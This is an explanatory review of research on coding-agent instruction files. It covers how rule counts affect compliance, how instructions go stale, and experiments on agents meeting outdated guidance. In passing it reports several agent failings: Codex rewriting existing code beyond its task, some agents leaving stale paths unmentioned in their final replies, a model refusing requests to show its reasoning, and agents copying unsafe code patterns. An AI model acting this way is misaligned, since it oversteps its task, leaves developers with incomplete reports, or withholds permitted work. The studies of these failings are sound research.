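The paper's headline improvement of 17.7% is relative, and equals between six and seven percentage points over the rewritten file or the file pruned without reasons. The gain over the unchanged original file was 2.1 points. The pruned file was 17% shorter but still held more than 90 instructions.

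The projects' own rewrites contained every instruction that the judges scored and few others. Surprisingly, agents followed those instructions less often with the rewrites than with the original file, which was four times as long. This may be because the longer files contained background that helped agents apply the rules.

The test is too small to settle this. It covered one round of pruning, and the two judges often disagreed about whether an instruction applied to a task. When Chakrabarti labelled 25 of these disagreements by hand, the labels matched one judge in 22 cases and the other in two. The reasons also came from a model's reading of the history, not from the people who wrote the rules.

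### How more instructions affect compliance

In benchmarks, models consistently follow a smaller share of their instructions as the number of instructions grows. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, combined up to 20 instructions about format, length and wording. With one instruction, all three models followed it about 96% of the time. With 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

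Contradictory instructions cause part of that fall. The researchers combined instructions at random, so one prompt could require both at most 50 words and at least 150. A request for output in JSON, a structured data format, made nine of the other instructions impossible to follow. Instruction files can develop similar contradictions when people add rules without rereading the old ones.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) gave 15 models between one and 12 requirements for a short text. It excluded impossible combinations, but the share of responses that met every requirement still fell steeply as requirements were added. GPT-5.5, the best model, fell below 50% at seven requirements, and 12 of the 15 models fell below 50% at three or fewer. The requirements were unusually strict, such as avoiding a particular letter throughout.

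Failures on different requirements were nearly independent, so the chance of meeting all of them fell much faster than the chance of meeting any particular one. This is the product rule for long jobs applied to a list of instructions. If an agent follows each of 40 rules in 96% of its responses, it follows all 40 in about 20% of them.

The same arithmetic helps to interpret the results in *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), which gave five models essay tasks with 10 to 160 rules. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of responses with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. A response that followed 79 of 80 rules counted as a failure, so the last figure doesn't mean that the model had stopped following instructions. But if all 80 rules matter, breaking one can spoil the work. Putting the rules in a list, a table or prose made little difference to how many the models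 could follow without breaking any.

Models can cope with more rules when only the share followed matters. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an earlier benchmark that required a business report to include up to 500 given words. When all 500 were required, the best of 20 models from 2025 included 68% of them. The review also describes a test with ten instructions. A model acting as judge marked 66% of responses as following all ten, while a program found that only 21% did. Studies that rely on model judges, including the test on real repositories, could therefore overstate compliance.

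In these benchmarks, every instruction applies to the same response, but many lines in an instruction file are irrelevant to any particular task. An agent writing refund code, for example, doesn't need the shop's rules for image sizes. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested this more realistic case in Claude Code. A CLAUDE.md file told the agent to begin every new or changed function with a particular comment, and McMillan varied the amount of other project guidance around that rule.

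| Length of CLAUDE.md | Functions with the required comment |
|---|---|
| 25 lines | 60.0% |
| 100 lines | 65.2% |
| 250 lines | 67.7% |
| 500 lines | 64.0% |

The longer files had no detectable effect on compliance, but the study could have missed a difference of less than about ten percentage points. Most of its 1,650 sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also tested compliance with one simple rule, while the benchmarks tested many rules that a single response had to follow at once.

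The type of task mattered much more than the length of the file. Agents added the comment to 84% of functions when they built a new button, but to only 45% when they changed an existing sidebar. Within a session, the odds of compliance fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function. Shortening the file would probably not have fixed either problem. A team could enforce a rule this mechanical with a hook that rejects functions without the comment, then delete the line from CLAUDE.md.

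## How instructions fall out of date, and how often

An instruction can become wrong without anyone editing it, because the things it describes change. At the online shop, the team changed how it stores prices but didn't update AGENTS.md. Instructions also go out of date when a library moves to a new version, when a company changes a policy, when someone corrects one copy of a text but not another, and when a newer model no longer needs a workaround.

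### Changes in code, tools and policy

It is easiest to tell when an instruction went out of date if the cause was a moved file, because the project's history records the day the path stopped working. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) traced three lines with outdated paths in active open-source projects. Each line was correct until developers moved the code, and each was still in its file when the researchers scanned the projects.

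| Project | What the outdated line gives | When the code moved | Later edits to the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| pyflow, which analyses Python programs | The command for running a group of tests | 14 July 2026 | 2 |
| cog, which packages machine-learning models | The location of an interface | February 2026 | 13 |
| aghub, a project in the language Rust | The steps for adding an agent | March 2026 | 4 |

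Maintainers edited these files 19 times after the lines became wrong and left the lines in place every time. A recent edit is therefore poor evidence that anyone has checked the rest of the file.

A new version of a library can make an instruction wrong even if no file moves. Supabase, which makes a database platform, builds its dashboard with React, a library for web interfaces. In a commit that lists Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author, Supabase added a note to one of its skills that the dashboard used React 18, so agents should skip React 19 patterns. The note was useful then, because React 18 lacks some features of React 19. The same commit also cleaned up other instructions, for example by removing a broken reference to AGENTS.md.

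Supabase later moved the dashboard to React 19. According to Xu and Wu, the note stayed in the skill for another 13 days, steering agents away from the version the dashboard now used.

Xu and Wu found a similar case in the repository of OpenAI's Codex. An AGENTS.md file contained an instruction for agents to keep a certain document up to date, and the instruction remained for 24 days after someone deleted the document. Unlike an outdated path, this instruction couldn't be fixed by supplying a new path.

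Both companies' maintainers eventually corrected their files, so the duration of those two errors is known. When Mehtiyev and colleagues scanned cog and aghub, the lines there were still wrong, after more than four months in cog and more than three in aghub. The researchers chose all of these cases as examples, so the cases don't establish how long a stale line typically lasts.

Sometimes nobody can tell whether a wrong instruction was ever right. *Agents will find your docs. Have you checked if they're still right?* (Yohannan, 2026) describes a skill for CircleCI, a service that builds and tests software. The skill sent Yohannan, who works on CircleCI's documentation, to a web address that did not exist, even though CircleCI's command-line tool could already do the same job. The address may once have worked, or an agent may have invented it when writing the skill. If it was invented, searching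 the product's history for the change that broke the instruction would find nothing.

A policy may change without any change to the code. Suppose the shop shortens its refund period from 60 days to 30 and tells staff by email. If the payment code enforces the period, a developer can compare the runbook with the code. But if staff apply the rule by hand, every test still passes, and only someone who knows about the decision can tell that the runbook is wrong.

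### Copies that no longer agree

The aghub project had two instruction files, and whoever updated one with the new location for new agents left the old location in the other. A team can avoid this by keeping each fact in one place. Supabase's tidying commit did so for one skill, moving the important content of several smaller files into SKILL.md and deleting the originals.

A publisher can't delete copies of a skill that are on other people's computers. CircleCI has since corrected its skill, but Yohannan notes that users don't automatically learn that an installed skill is outdated. By default, this is true even when the publisher packages its skills as plugins with numbered releases. Wrong copies can therefore stay in use after the publisher has corrected the original.

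### Workarounds for older models

An instruction written to compensate for a model's weakness can become unnecessary when the weakness disappears. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes an agent for long tasks that used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model tended to finish too early as it approached its context limit, so engineers made the harness clear the context. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this, and the resets became "dead weight". The resets were part of the harness rather than a written instruction, but prompts contain similar workarounds.

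*The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports a much larger cut: Anthropic removed more than four fifths of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, and found no decline on its coding evaluations. One of the old rules was to write no comments by default and never more than one short line. This was wrong for some users even at the time, but Anthropic accepted that because older models often wrote incorrect comments.

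The new prompt instead tells Claude to match the comments, naming and style of the surrounding code. This rule is also less likely to go out of date, because it refers the model to the code without describing it.

According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Claude Fable 5 and can lower the quality of its work. Instructions that tell the model to write out its reasoning in the answer can trigger a refusal, and the system may then pass the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

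OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* similarly recommends starting with the smallest prompt that works, because older prompts often spell out steps that earlier models needed. It also advises developers to stop supplying the current date, which the model already has. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* suggests reconsidering instructions such as "be concise", since the model writes more concisely by default.

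The two companies know their models well, but these guides contain little measurement and no figures for how much an old instruction lowers quality. Anthropic tested the removal as a whole on its own coding evaluations, so its result doesn't show which deletions were safe. The result also concerns a system prompt, which mostly describes how to behave. A project's instruction file also contains facts, and even a more capable model can't know the shop's refund policy unless someone writes it down.

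When an orchestrator runs on a new model and gives simple tasks to subagents on an older one, a workaround in their shared instruction file may be unnecessary for the orchestrator but still necessary for the subagents.

### A checker for missing code

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, tested whether an existing program could find outdated instructions automatically. The program, DOCER, checks whether README files and wikis mention code that no longer exists. The researchers used its detection rules, without adapting them, on 612 instruction files from 356 public repositories. For each file, the procedure has four steps:

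1. Extract every term in the current file that resembles a code element, such as a function, a constant or a file path.
2. Search for each term in the source code as it was when the instruction file first entered the repository.
3. Search for it again in the current source code.
4. Flag the term as stale if it was there at first and is now gone. If it appears in neither version, discard it.

In one project, for example, CLAUDE.md still referred to the function send_risk_lookup after developers had removed it from the code. In another, an instruction file referred to runDAGs, a function that developers had apparently renamed when they rewrote the user interface.

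| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Terms extracted | 29,454 |
| Terms found in the original source code | 18,048 |
| Of these, terms missing from the current source code | 230 (1.27%) |
| Repositories with at least one missing term | 82 of 356 (23.0%) |

The 95% confidence interval for the last figure is 18.8% to 27.2%. At least half of the affected repositories had only one flagged term, and the maximum was 20.

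One of the researchers examined 50 flagged terms and judged 32 genuine, 12 false and 6 unclear. The false alarms came from search patterns so broad that they matched ordinary English words that had once appeared in the source code. If the same share (64%) of all flags is genuine, a repository with one flag has a 64% chance of containing an outdated reference, and a repository with several flags has a higher chance. Roughly 15% to 19% of repositories would then contain a genuine case.

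DOCER also misses some outdated references because it compares only two points in time. Suppose a project creates AGENTS.md in January and a developer adds a function's name to it in March. If the function was not in the code in January, DOCER ignores the name, even if the function is later deleted. DOCER could miss many such references, since maintainers mostly add text to these files. The procedure excluded 11,406 terms, or 39%, because they were not in the original source code. Many were probably never code, but some may have been added later. Treude and Baltes therefore treat the 23.0% as a sign that the method can work, not as a precise estimate.

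Mehtiyev and colleagues found their three cases with a different check. Their script looked for paths that had once existed in a project's history but were now gone. Two coding agents then judged whether the instruction file still presented each path as current. This method can catch references added after the file's first version and filter out some false alarms, but the researchers used it to find examples and did not estimate how common such cases are.

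Both checks detect an outdated instruction only if it contains a name or path that no longer exists. The shop's line, "Store all money amounts as floating-point numbers", contains no such name, so both would miss it. They would also miss a procedure that lists existing commands in the wrong order, or a rule whose reason has expired. For example, a team might ban upgrading a library because a payment partner can't support the new version. The ban would still pass both checks after the partner upgraded its system.

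Treude and Baltes suggest adapting other tools that compare comments, tool descriptions, architecture documents or installation instructions with the software. When they wrote, nobody had tested these tools on instruction files. They also warn that a team's conventions are hard to turn into a code search.

### Files that nobody edits

In 441 private repositories from 27 companies, developers never modified 73.8% of AI configuration files after the first commit (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026, *A Few Pages of Markdown*). Xu and Wu cite this figure as further support for their claim that most instruction files are never updated.

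Only 217 of the 441 repositories contained a confirmed AI configuration file, so the evidence is narrower than it first appears. Those 217 contained 1,046 such files in total, and the analysis of adoption over time used 196 repositories. The files include settings, agent definitions and stored commands as well as instructions, and a settings file may need no changes for a long time.

Many of the files were also new. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues followed the repositories from January 2025 to February 2026, so they had at most two months to observe changes to a file created in January 2026.

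Public projects seem to edit their instruction files more often. In the sample by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, most files for each tool changed after their first commit. That study covered only the main instruction files, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of file rather than habits inside companies. In the larger public dataset by Cardoen and colleagues, instruction files averaged 3.3 revisions, compared with 2.3 for skills and 2.1 for subagent definitions.

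None of these figures measures how many files are wrong, because an unedited file is still correct if nothing it describes has changed. Whether a file contains an error depends more on its age and the number of things it describes. Suppose a file makes 30 statements about a project, and each has a 0.5% chance per month of becoming wrong. After a year without edits, about 94% of the statements are still correct on average, but the file has an 84% chance of containing at least one error.

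Configuration files that an agent generates when a developer first sets it up may need especially careful checking. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) calls it "Init Fossilization" when such a draft becomes the permanent configuration. These files often contain instructions that are no longer relevant to the project. If nobody reviewed the draft, it may also have contained errors from the start.

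### What maintainers change in skills

Edit counts don't show whether maintainers were correcting outdated text or adding something new. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao et al., 2026) examined this for skills in public GitHub repositories that were active between September 2025 and April 2026. The researchers found 296,051 candidate skill files and kept those with more than three commits, which removed most of the unmaintained skills and left 84,200 skills with 750,898 commits.

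Even among the remaining skills, 58.5% changed fewer than five times after creation. Only 4% changed more than 20 times, and most of these came with extra documents, scripts or project-specific resources, so they depend on more things that can change.

When a skill did change twice, the second change followed within a week in 83.1% of cases. This figure measures only the time between edits, so it doesn't show that authors pay close attention to their skills. If an author revises a skill four times in the first week and then abandons it for six months, only the short intervals count.

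The researchers looked more closely at 5,628 skills that had more than ten commits and came from repositories with more than 40 stars, a rough measure of popularity on GitHub. A language model labelled the type of each change and the maintainer's reason for it. Its labels matched human labels 82% of the time for type and 84% for reason.

Half of the changes (50.4%) improved skills that already worked, for example by adding a missing step or making the description easier to match to a task. Another 13% removed or simplified text. About 18% updated a skill's knowledge, data formats, interfaces, workflow or resources to match something that had changed around it. These are the closest to repairs of stale instructions, but they include only cases where a maintainer noticed the problem and acted on it, so the share of skills that had gone out of date could be much higher.

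Some kinds of maintenance were rare:

- Changes to a skill's overall structure made up 2.4% of the total.
- Changes to verification steps, which tell an agent how to check its result, made up 4.7%.
- Changes to recovery steps, which tell it what to do after a failure, made up 7.1%.

Maintainers changed the main working steps of skills about four times as often as the verification steps. Huang and colleagues conclude that developers pay too little attention to reliability, but part of this difference arises because only 35.2% of skills contain any verification steps and 49.6% contain recovery steps. After a rough adjustment for how many skills contain each part, the ratio falls to about 1.4. The larger problem seems to be that most skills never had a verification step to maintain. Without one, an agent is less likely to notice that the rest of the skill is outdated.

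Changes intended to improve security were also rare, and their effect was hard to detect. The researchers confirmed 876 such commits by hand and ran two security scanners on the skills before and after each one. Cisco's scanner reported fewer serious risks after 15.2% of the commits and more after 12.5%, while Snyk's reported fewer after 10.8% and more after 7.3%. For most commits the number stayed the same, which could mean that the edits achieved little or that the scanners don't detect the improvements.

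## What agents do with an outdated instruction

An outdated instruction does harm only if an agent acts on it. An agent that opens the code can often see that an instruction no longer matches it, and could then ignore the instruction. Two experiments from autumn 2026 tested whether agents do this. In one, the outdated instructions concerned coding conventions, and agents nearly always followed them. In the other, the instructions gave old paths to files that had moved. Agents tried those paths when a task led them to the files, then usually worked around the failed lookup.

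### Conventions that the code no longer uses

Each of Xu and Wu's 40 Python projects had three to eight modules, a passing test suite, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. The existing code consistently used one convention, while the instruction file asked for another. For example, the code might record messages through Python's logging system while the file told agents to use print(). Each feature required four or five of 16 such choices. For every choice, the conventions in the file and the code were swapped in some projects, so a model that preferred logging would tend to follow the file in some projects and the code in others.

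The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol. Each agent attempted every project four times, twice with a safeguard sentence added to the developer's personal instruction file and twice without it, for 320 runs in total. A script classified the new code. Claude Opus 5.5, which was not shown which runs had the sentence, read the final replies and recorded whether each one mentioned the conflict. The table covers the runs without the sentence.

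| Without the extra sentence | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the outdated file | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| Choices that matched the existing code | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| Final replies that mentioned the conflict | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

Across both agents, 90.1% of choices followed the file and 4.2% followed the code. The remainder matched neither.

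Claude Code noticed the conflict almost every time and followed the file anyway. One of its replies listed four existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code needed correcting. In a quarter of its runs, Codex changed existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine existing files. In the kanbanlite project, it replaced a fixed list of named values with plain strings to follow AGENTS.md, and the original tests could no longer import the list.

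The two exceptions were Claude Code's choices about money and about configuration, where it followed the file less than half the time. So it might sometimes have ignored the shop's line about floating-point numbers, while Codex would probably have followed it.

In an earlier experiment, described in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) put a written standard and contradictory code in the same project. In all 39 trials, agents followed the standard on every contested decision, even when it required the worse practice, such as dividing money into floating-point amounts while the existing code used integer cents. The tasks included an instruction to reread the standard, which may have given it more weight than an ordinary instruction file has.

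### Why agents follow the file

Xu and Wu attribute the result to the instruction hierarchy, under which a project's instruction file outranks the code that an agent reads through a tool. This causes trouble because developers often write descriptions as commands. For example, "Use print() for progress messages" describes how the code looked when someone wrote the line. When the code changes, the description becomes false, but it is still worded as a command and still outranks the code.

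Claude Code also tells the model that the file's instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior". The effect does not require this wording, because Codex adds no such text and followed the file even more often.

The account is plausible, but rank alone doesn't explain all the evidence. Mohammadi and colleagues kept their standard in an ordinary project file, so agents presumably read it through a tool, just as they read the code. The agents still followed the standard every time, perhaps because the task had directed them to it.

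A second experiment separates rank from wording. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, asked agents to add an endpoint, an address that answers requests, to a small web service. All six existing endpoints used one convention, and the researchers wanted the agents to use another. They put their guidance in the task description, where it had the rank of a user's message:

| Guidance in the task description | Runs that worked and used the new convention |
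|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| An example of the new convention in code | 38 of 60 |
| A written rule that overrides existing code | 59 of 60 |
| Both | 60 of 60 |

The example and the rule had the same rank, but the rule worked far better. For one convention, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored the example in all 15 runs. Stating the priority explicitly therefore seems to matter, as well as where the text is placed.

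### One sentence that puts the code first

Xu and Wu added a sentence instructing agents to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when a project's documentation and code disagree, and to list each inconsistency in the final reply. They put it in the developer's personal instruction file, which both harnesses load in every project.

The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4% across both agents. Claude Code reached 94.4%, up from 7.5%, and Codex reached 88.3%, up from 0.8%. Codex stopped rewriting existing code, and the share of runs that passed all tests rose from 89.4% to 100%. Both agents mentioned conflicts in all 160 runs.

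The sentence is useful partly because nobody has to find the stale line first. A developer can also use the reported conflicts to correct the file. But the experiment always tested the sentence's two halves together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Being asked for a list may have made Codex compare the file with the code, which it had rarely mentioned doing before.

### When the code is at fault

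In all 40 projects, the instruction file was the outdated source, so following the code was always correct. The experiment therefore measures how well agents obey the sentence, but not whether the sentence is a good rule for projects where either the file or the code may be wrong.

The sentence would do harm in cases such as a deliberate migration. Suppose the online shop had updated AGENTS.md on the day it chose integer cents, and planned to convert the old code over the following months. Agents following the sentence would copy the old code's use of floating-point numbers, adding to the code left to convert.

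Agents otherwise handle such a migration well. When Zhu and colleagues added a rule about a new response format to the instruction files of four open-source projects, the number of runs that worked and used the format rose from 0 to 117 out of 120. They did not test what happens if a developer's personal file also contains a sentence giving the code precedence, which would leave the agent with two instructions with opposite priorities.

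Security flaws are a more serious case. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on 20 pairs of tasks that involved filling in missing code in real C and C++ projects. The tasks in each pair differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project included a memory-safety check.

Agents wrote safe code much less often when the surrounding code was unsafe. The gap ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points, with GPT-5.6 Sol at the top of that range, falling from 91% to 42%. Telling agents to follow the project's structure and style widened the gap to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them not to copy bugs, or giving them a general reminder about security, narrowed it to between 11 and 32 points.

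The agents could often recognise the problem afterwards. When three of them were asked to review their own unsafe code, they found the flaw in about 70% of cases. When asked to explain the code, they cited similar unsafe code elsewhere in about 77% of cases. As with Claude Code and the outdated conventions, an agent's ability to recognise a problem did not reliably change what it wrote.

Xu and Wu's sentence applies only where documentation and code disagree, so it is narrower than an instruction to follow the project's style. But if AGENTS.md requires a length check that the old code lacks, the two disagree, and an agent following the sentence would leave the check out.

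Xu and Wu distinguish rules, such as "Run the tests before you commit", from descriptions, such as "We use print for progress messages". An agent can check a description against the code, but code cannot show a rule to be false. A team could restrict the sentence to descriptions and exempt security rules and planned migrations, although nobody has tested that version. The request to report inconsistencies is safe in either case, because the report helps a developer whether the instruction or the code is wrong.

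### A test command that runs no tests

Mehtiyev and colleagues tested real outdated lines instead of constructed ones, using the three described in the previous section: pyflow's test command, cog's code location and aghub's steps for adding an agent. For each line, they kept the code the same and prepared three versions of the instruction files: one with the outdated line left in, one with it corrected and one with it deleted.

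The agents had to fix 22 bugs that the projects' own tests could detect, eight each in pyflow and aghub and six in cog. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both in Claude Code, attempted each bug five to seven times with each version, for 732 runs in total.

One pyflow bug shows how a stale command can look like a successful check. AGENTS.md tells agents to run a group of tests with the command "pytest tests/ifds", but the tests have moved to tests/analysis/ifds. The researchers reversed a condition in the code so that one test would fail. In a typical run with the outdated line, Sonnet did the following:

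1. It found the faulty condition with one search, read the file and corrected it.
2. It ran the documented command to check the fix, and piped the output through "tail", a small program that shows only the last lines.
3. Pytest could not find the folder, so it ran no tests and exited with an error.
4. The shell reported the exit status of the last program in the pipe. That program was tail, which had worked, so Claude Code recorded the call as successful.
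5. The printed text did state that no tests had run. Sonnet made two more attempts before it had checked the fix properly.

Checking took one call with the corrected line and two with the line deleted. All three runs fixed the bug, and no one could have told them apart from the result alone.

In 64 of the 80 pyflow runs with the outdated command, at least one call ran no tests, and Claude Code marked none of those calls as an error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check of the finished fix ran no tests, compared with none of its 40 runs with the corrected command. Haiku sometimes discarded the error message too, and two of its runs never went on to run tests anywhere else.

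Agents did not follow every outdated line:

| Runs that used the old path | Line left in | Line deleted | Line corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Code location (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |
| Steps for adding an agent (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

The task largely determined whether an agent used the outdated line. Every pyflow fix ended with a test, so nearly every run reached the test command. The cog bugs were chosen so that none required the file named in the outdated line. This tested whether the line would distract agents from nearby work, and it did not.

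In aghub, agents looked in the old folder less often when the bug report named the faulty function. When the report described only the general area of the fault, they looked there in 39 of 40 runs. When it named the function, Haiku looked there in 4 of 20 runs and Sonnet in 12 of 20, even though Sonnet's report also included the function's current location.

### Small costs and missing repairs

The outdated lines made no detectable difference to whether agents fixed the bugs. Agents succeeded in 242 of 244 runs with the line left in, 240 with it corrected and 242 with it deleted.

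The extra effort was also hard to detect. Only one overall comparison showed a clear difference. Sonnet typically made 7.8 tool calls per run with pyflow's outdated command and 5.8 with the correct one. Mehtiyev and colleagues treat even this result as exploratory, because the interval for the difference includes zero after a correction for the number of comparisons. Haiku followed the outdated command just as often, but its runs varied too much to show an effect. It typically made fewer calls with the outdated command than with the correct one.

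In aghub, the stale line led both models to make about two extra calls per task when the bug report was vague, and almost none when the report named the function. The bugs were small, so these results may not apply to harder work.

Of the 133 runs that used an outdated path, 130 reached the current one, typically within two calls. Most of them found it by searching the project. The final reply mentioned the outdated path in only 21 runs, and none of those replies suggested correcting the instruction. No agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs.

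The agents were asked to fix a bug, so leaving CLAUDE.md unchanged did not go against the request. In 22 of its 120 aghub runs, Haiku pointed out other outdated parts of the file, often explaining that it had left them because they were not part of the bug. An explicit request to update the file might have changed this, but the experiment did not include one. Without such a request, the developer gets a working fix but usually isn't told that the next agent will lose time on the same outdated instruction.

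The researchers suggest four safeguards, which they did not test. A harness could warn about paths that don't exist when it loads an instruction file. With the pipefail setting on, the shell could report a failure anywhere in a pipe. An agent could treat "no tests ran" as a failed check. An agent that works around a missing path could also propose the one-line correction to the instruction file in its final reply.

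### Why the two experiments disagree

Xu and Wu found that outdated instructions changed most of the new code, while Mehtiyev and colleagues found almost no effect on the finished work. The results differ mainly because outdated paths fail when agents use them, unlike outdated conventions.

An agent told to use a folder that no longer exists gets an error or an empty result. It can't finish the task that way, so it looks for another way, and the missing folder shows that the instruction is wrong. By contrast, an instruction to use print() still produces working code after a team has moved to logging, so the agent has no practical reason to question it.

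An outdated path therefore wastes steps during a run but doesn't change the final code. In four of the pyflow tasks, all 15 of Sonnet's runs produced identical patches whatever the instruction file contained. An outdated convention wastes no steps, but its effects remain in the code.

The shop's instruction about money behaves like a convention at first, because code that uses floating point for refunds runs without an error. The failure becomes visible only when someone checks the amount of a refund.

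### Correct the line or delete it

In both kinds of experiment, correcting an outdated line worked better than deleting it. Deleting is quicker, because nobody has to work out what the line should now be.

For conventions, Mohammadi and colleagues compared three conditions, with ten trials in each and 3,385 scored decisions in total. The existing code followed the better practice. Agents used that practice in 100% of decisions when a written standard agreed with the code, in 33% when there was no written standard, and in none when the standard required the worse practice.

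Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that an outdated standard is worse than none. The middle figure is also a reason not to delete the standard, since agents with good examples available still missed two thirds of the better choices.

Deleting outdated paths prevented most of the wasted steps, but in 20 of 80 aghub runs, agents guessed the old folder from the structure of the code even though no file mentioned it any longer. Deleting pyflow's outdated test command didn't reduce Sonnet's calls, which stayed at 7.8 per run because Sonnet then had to work out how to run the tests.

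If no task ever uses cog's code location, though, deleting the line that gives it loses nothing. Deletion is also the better choice when the team knows a line is wrong but doesn't yet know what should replace it.

### What one wrong line costs in a month

Suppose agents make 200 runs a day on a project, and each run loses two tool calls to an outdated test command. That is 400 calls a day, or 12,000 in a 30-day month. At five seconds a call, agents would spend about 17 hours a month on a mistake that a developer could correct by editing one line.

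The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If only a quarter of the runs use that group of tests, the total is 3,000 extra calls. The figure of two extra calls also comes from one model, one command and small bugs, and the same experiment detected no increase for Haiku.

The cleanup work from an outdated convention accumulates differently. Suppose one in fifty of the same 200 daily runs writes code that handles money, and each of those follows the outdated line in AGENTS.md. After a month the project contains 120 pieces of code in the wrong format. Correcting the line prevents new ones, but somebody still has to find and convert the existing 120, and other agents will read them until that happens.

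### How the error outlives the session

An agent's code remains after its context is gone. If the refund code stores floating-point amounts, the next agent that compares AGENTS.md with the payments folder will find some code that matches the file. That code looks like independent confirmation of the instruction, although an earlier agent wrote it by following that instruction.

Even a few such examples can influence later agents. In the web-service experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the service had three existing endpoints of the kind the agents had to extend, and the task included an instruction to follow existing conventions. Agents copied an alternative convention in 21% of runs when one of the three endpoints used it, 49% when two did, and 96% when all three did. Location also mattered. In one test, moving a single example to another file raised adoption from 0 to 11 of 15 runs.

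This spread also weakens the sentence that gives the code precedence. The sentence works when the code is consistent, but agents can't tell from it which convention to follow once some of the code has been written to match a stale instruction and "the existing code" includes both. Xu and Wu tested only projects whose code used one convention throughout.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes this kind of drift in an internal OpenAI product. Codex wrote all of the code, about a million lines in five months, and copied patterns already in the project, including poor ones. At first the team spent every Friday cleaning up. It later gave this work to Codex tasks that regularly search for departures from a set of written principles. This is one team's account and includes no comparison.

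Two studies of long sequences of changes suggest that undetected mistakes harm later work more than any general weakness of agent-written code does. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) examined 1,996 changes that agents made on top of earlier agents' work. In 68% of them, the starting code already failed tests for earlier changes. In those cases, agents rarely repaired the failures and succeeded less often at the new task. Where the earlier tests still passed, agent-written code was as good a starting point as code written by the developers.

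*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of twenty requests taken from real project histories. Agents that could complete most of the requests separately completed only about half of the chains. Telling an agent once that its work was wrong recovered part of the loss, but starting a fresh session without that information did not. Neither study planted a stale instruction, so they show how errors persist in code but don't measure how many began in an instruction file.

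### Notes and memory

Agents can also copy an outdated instruction into other documents. Suppose a subagent at the shop finishes the refund work and adds "Refunds use floating-point amounts, checked against project rules" to the project's notes. A later agent then finds two sources that agree, AGENTS.md and the notes. If a developer corrects only AGENTS.md, the notes will still contain the error.

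*LEDGER* (2026), which studies memory for coding agents, describes this risk in general terms: an error can carry into later sessions if the memory returns an old value beside the current one, or gives a guess priority over what the user said.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a longer loop called error reproduction. An agent stores a faulty rule and follows it in later tasks, which the harness records. When the agent later draws lessons from those records, it can infer the same rule again. Deleting the original rule doesn't prevent this, because the records stay the same.

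To limit this, the researchers had their agents keep records of past tasks but discard any rule after using it once. They compared this design with three other kinds of memory, using three models and three simulated environments: household tasks, online shopping and science exercises. The table gives each design's unweighted average success rate across the nine combinations of model and environment.

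| What the agent keeps between tasks | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Rules drawn from past tasks | 49% |
| Records of past tasks and rules | 49% |
| Records only | 54% |
| Records only, with temporary rules written for each task | 60% |

Agents that kept rules alongside records did worse on average than agents that kept only records. This may be because errors in stored rules were reproduced, but a stored rule can also be correct and not suit the next task. The direct evidence for the loop is an association between earlier and later rules. The paper's own design doesn't eliminate the loop, since a temporary rule still influences the record that the agent keeps.

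*STALE* (2026) found that models could identify an outdated memory and still fail to act on the new information. In the benchmark's 400 scenarios, new information implicitly conflicts with something in memory. The models also tended to accept questions that assumed the old information was true. Claude Code likewise reported a conflict and then followed the file.

*EA-Graph* (2026) proposes a way to mark old notes as doubtful. It stores each verified claim with a hash (a short fingerprint) of the file the agent checked. If the hash no longer matches in a later session, the claim needs checking again. At the shop, this would flag the note about refunds once someone changed the payment code, but not before then, even if the code was wrong.

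### Outdated text among several agents

No published experiment seems to have given a working team of coding agents a project instruction that used to be correct and tracked it from the orchestrator to the finished code. In the closest experiment, Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice in six frameworks, and it reached nearly every agent. They measured whether agents repeated the notice but not how much it damaged a project.

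*S-Bus* (2026) tested an outdated view of the work rather than an outdated instruction. Four agents edited one shared text, and in some runs one of them stopped receiving updates after the fifth step. Results were corrupted in 29.1% of those runs and in 40.6% of the runs where all four agents stayed up to date, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

They attribute the surprising result to the arrangement, in which agents with identical information proposed overlapping changes to the same step while the outdated agent worked on something else. The outdated agent still had the correct problem statement, so the result doesn't suggest that outdated instructions are harmless.

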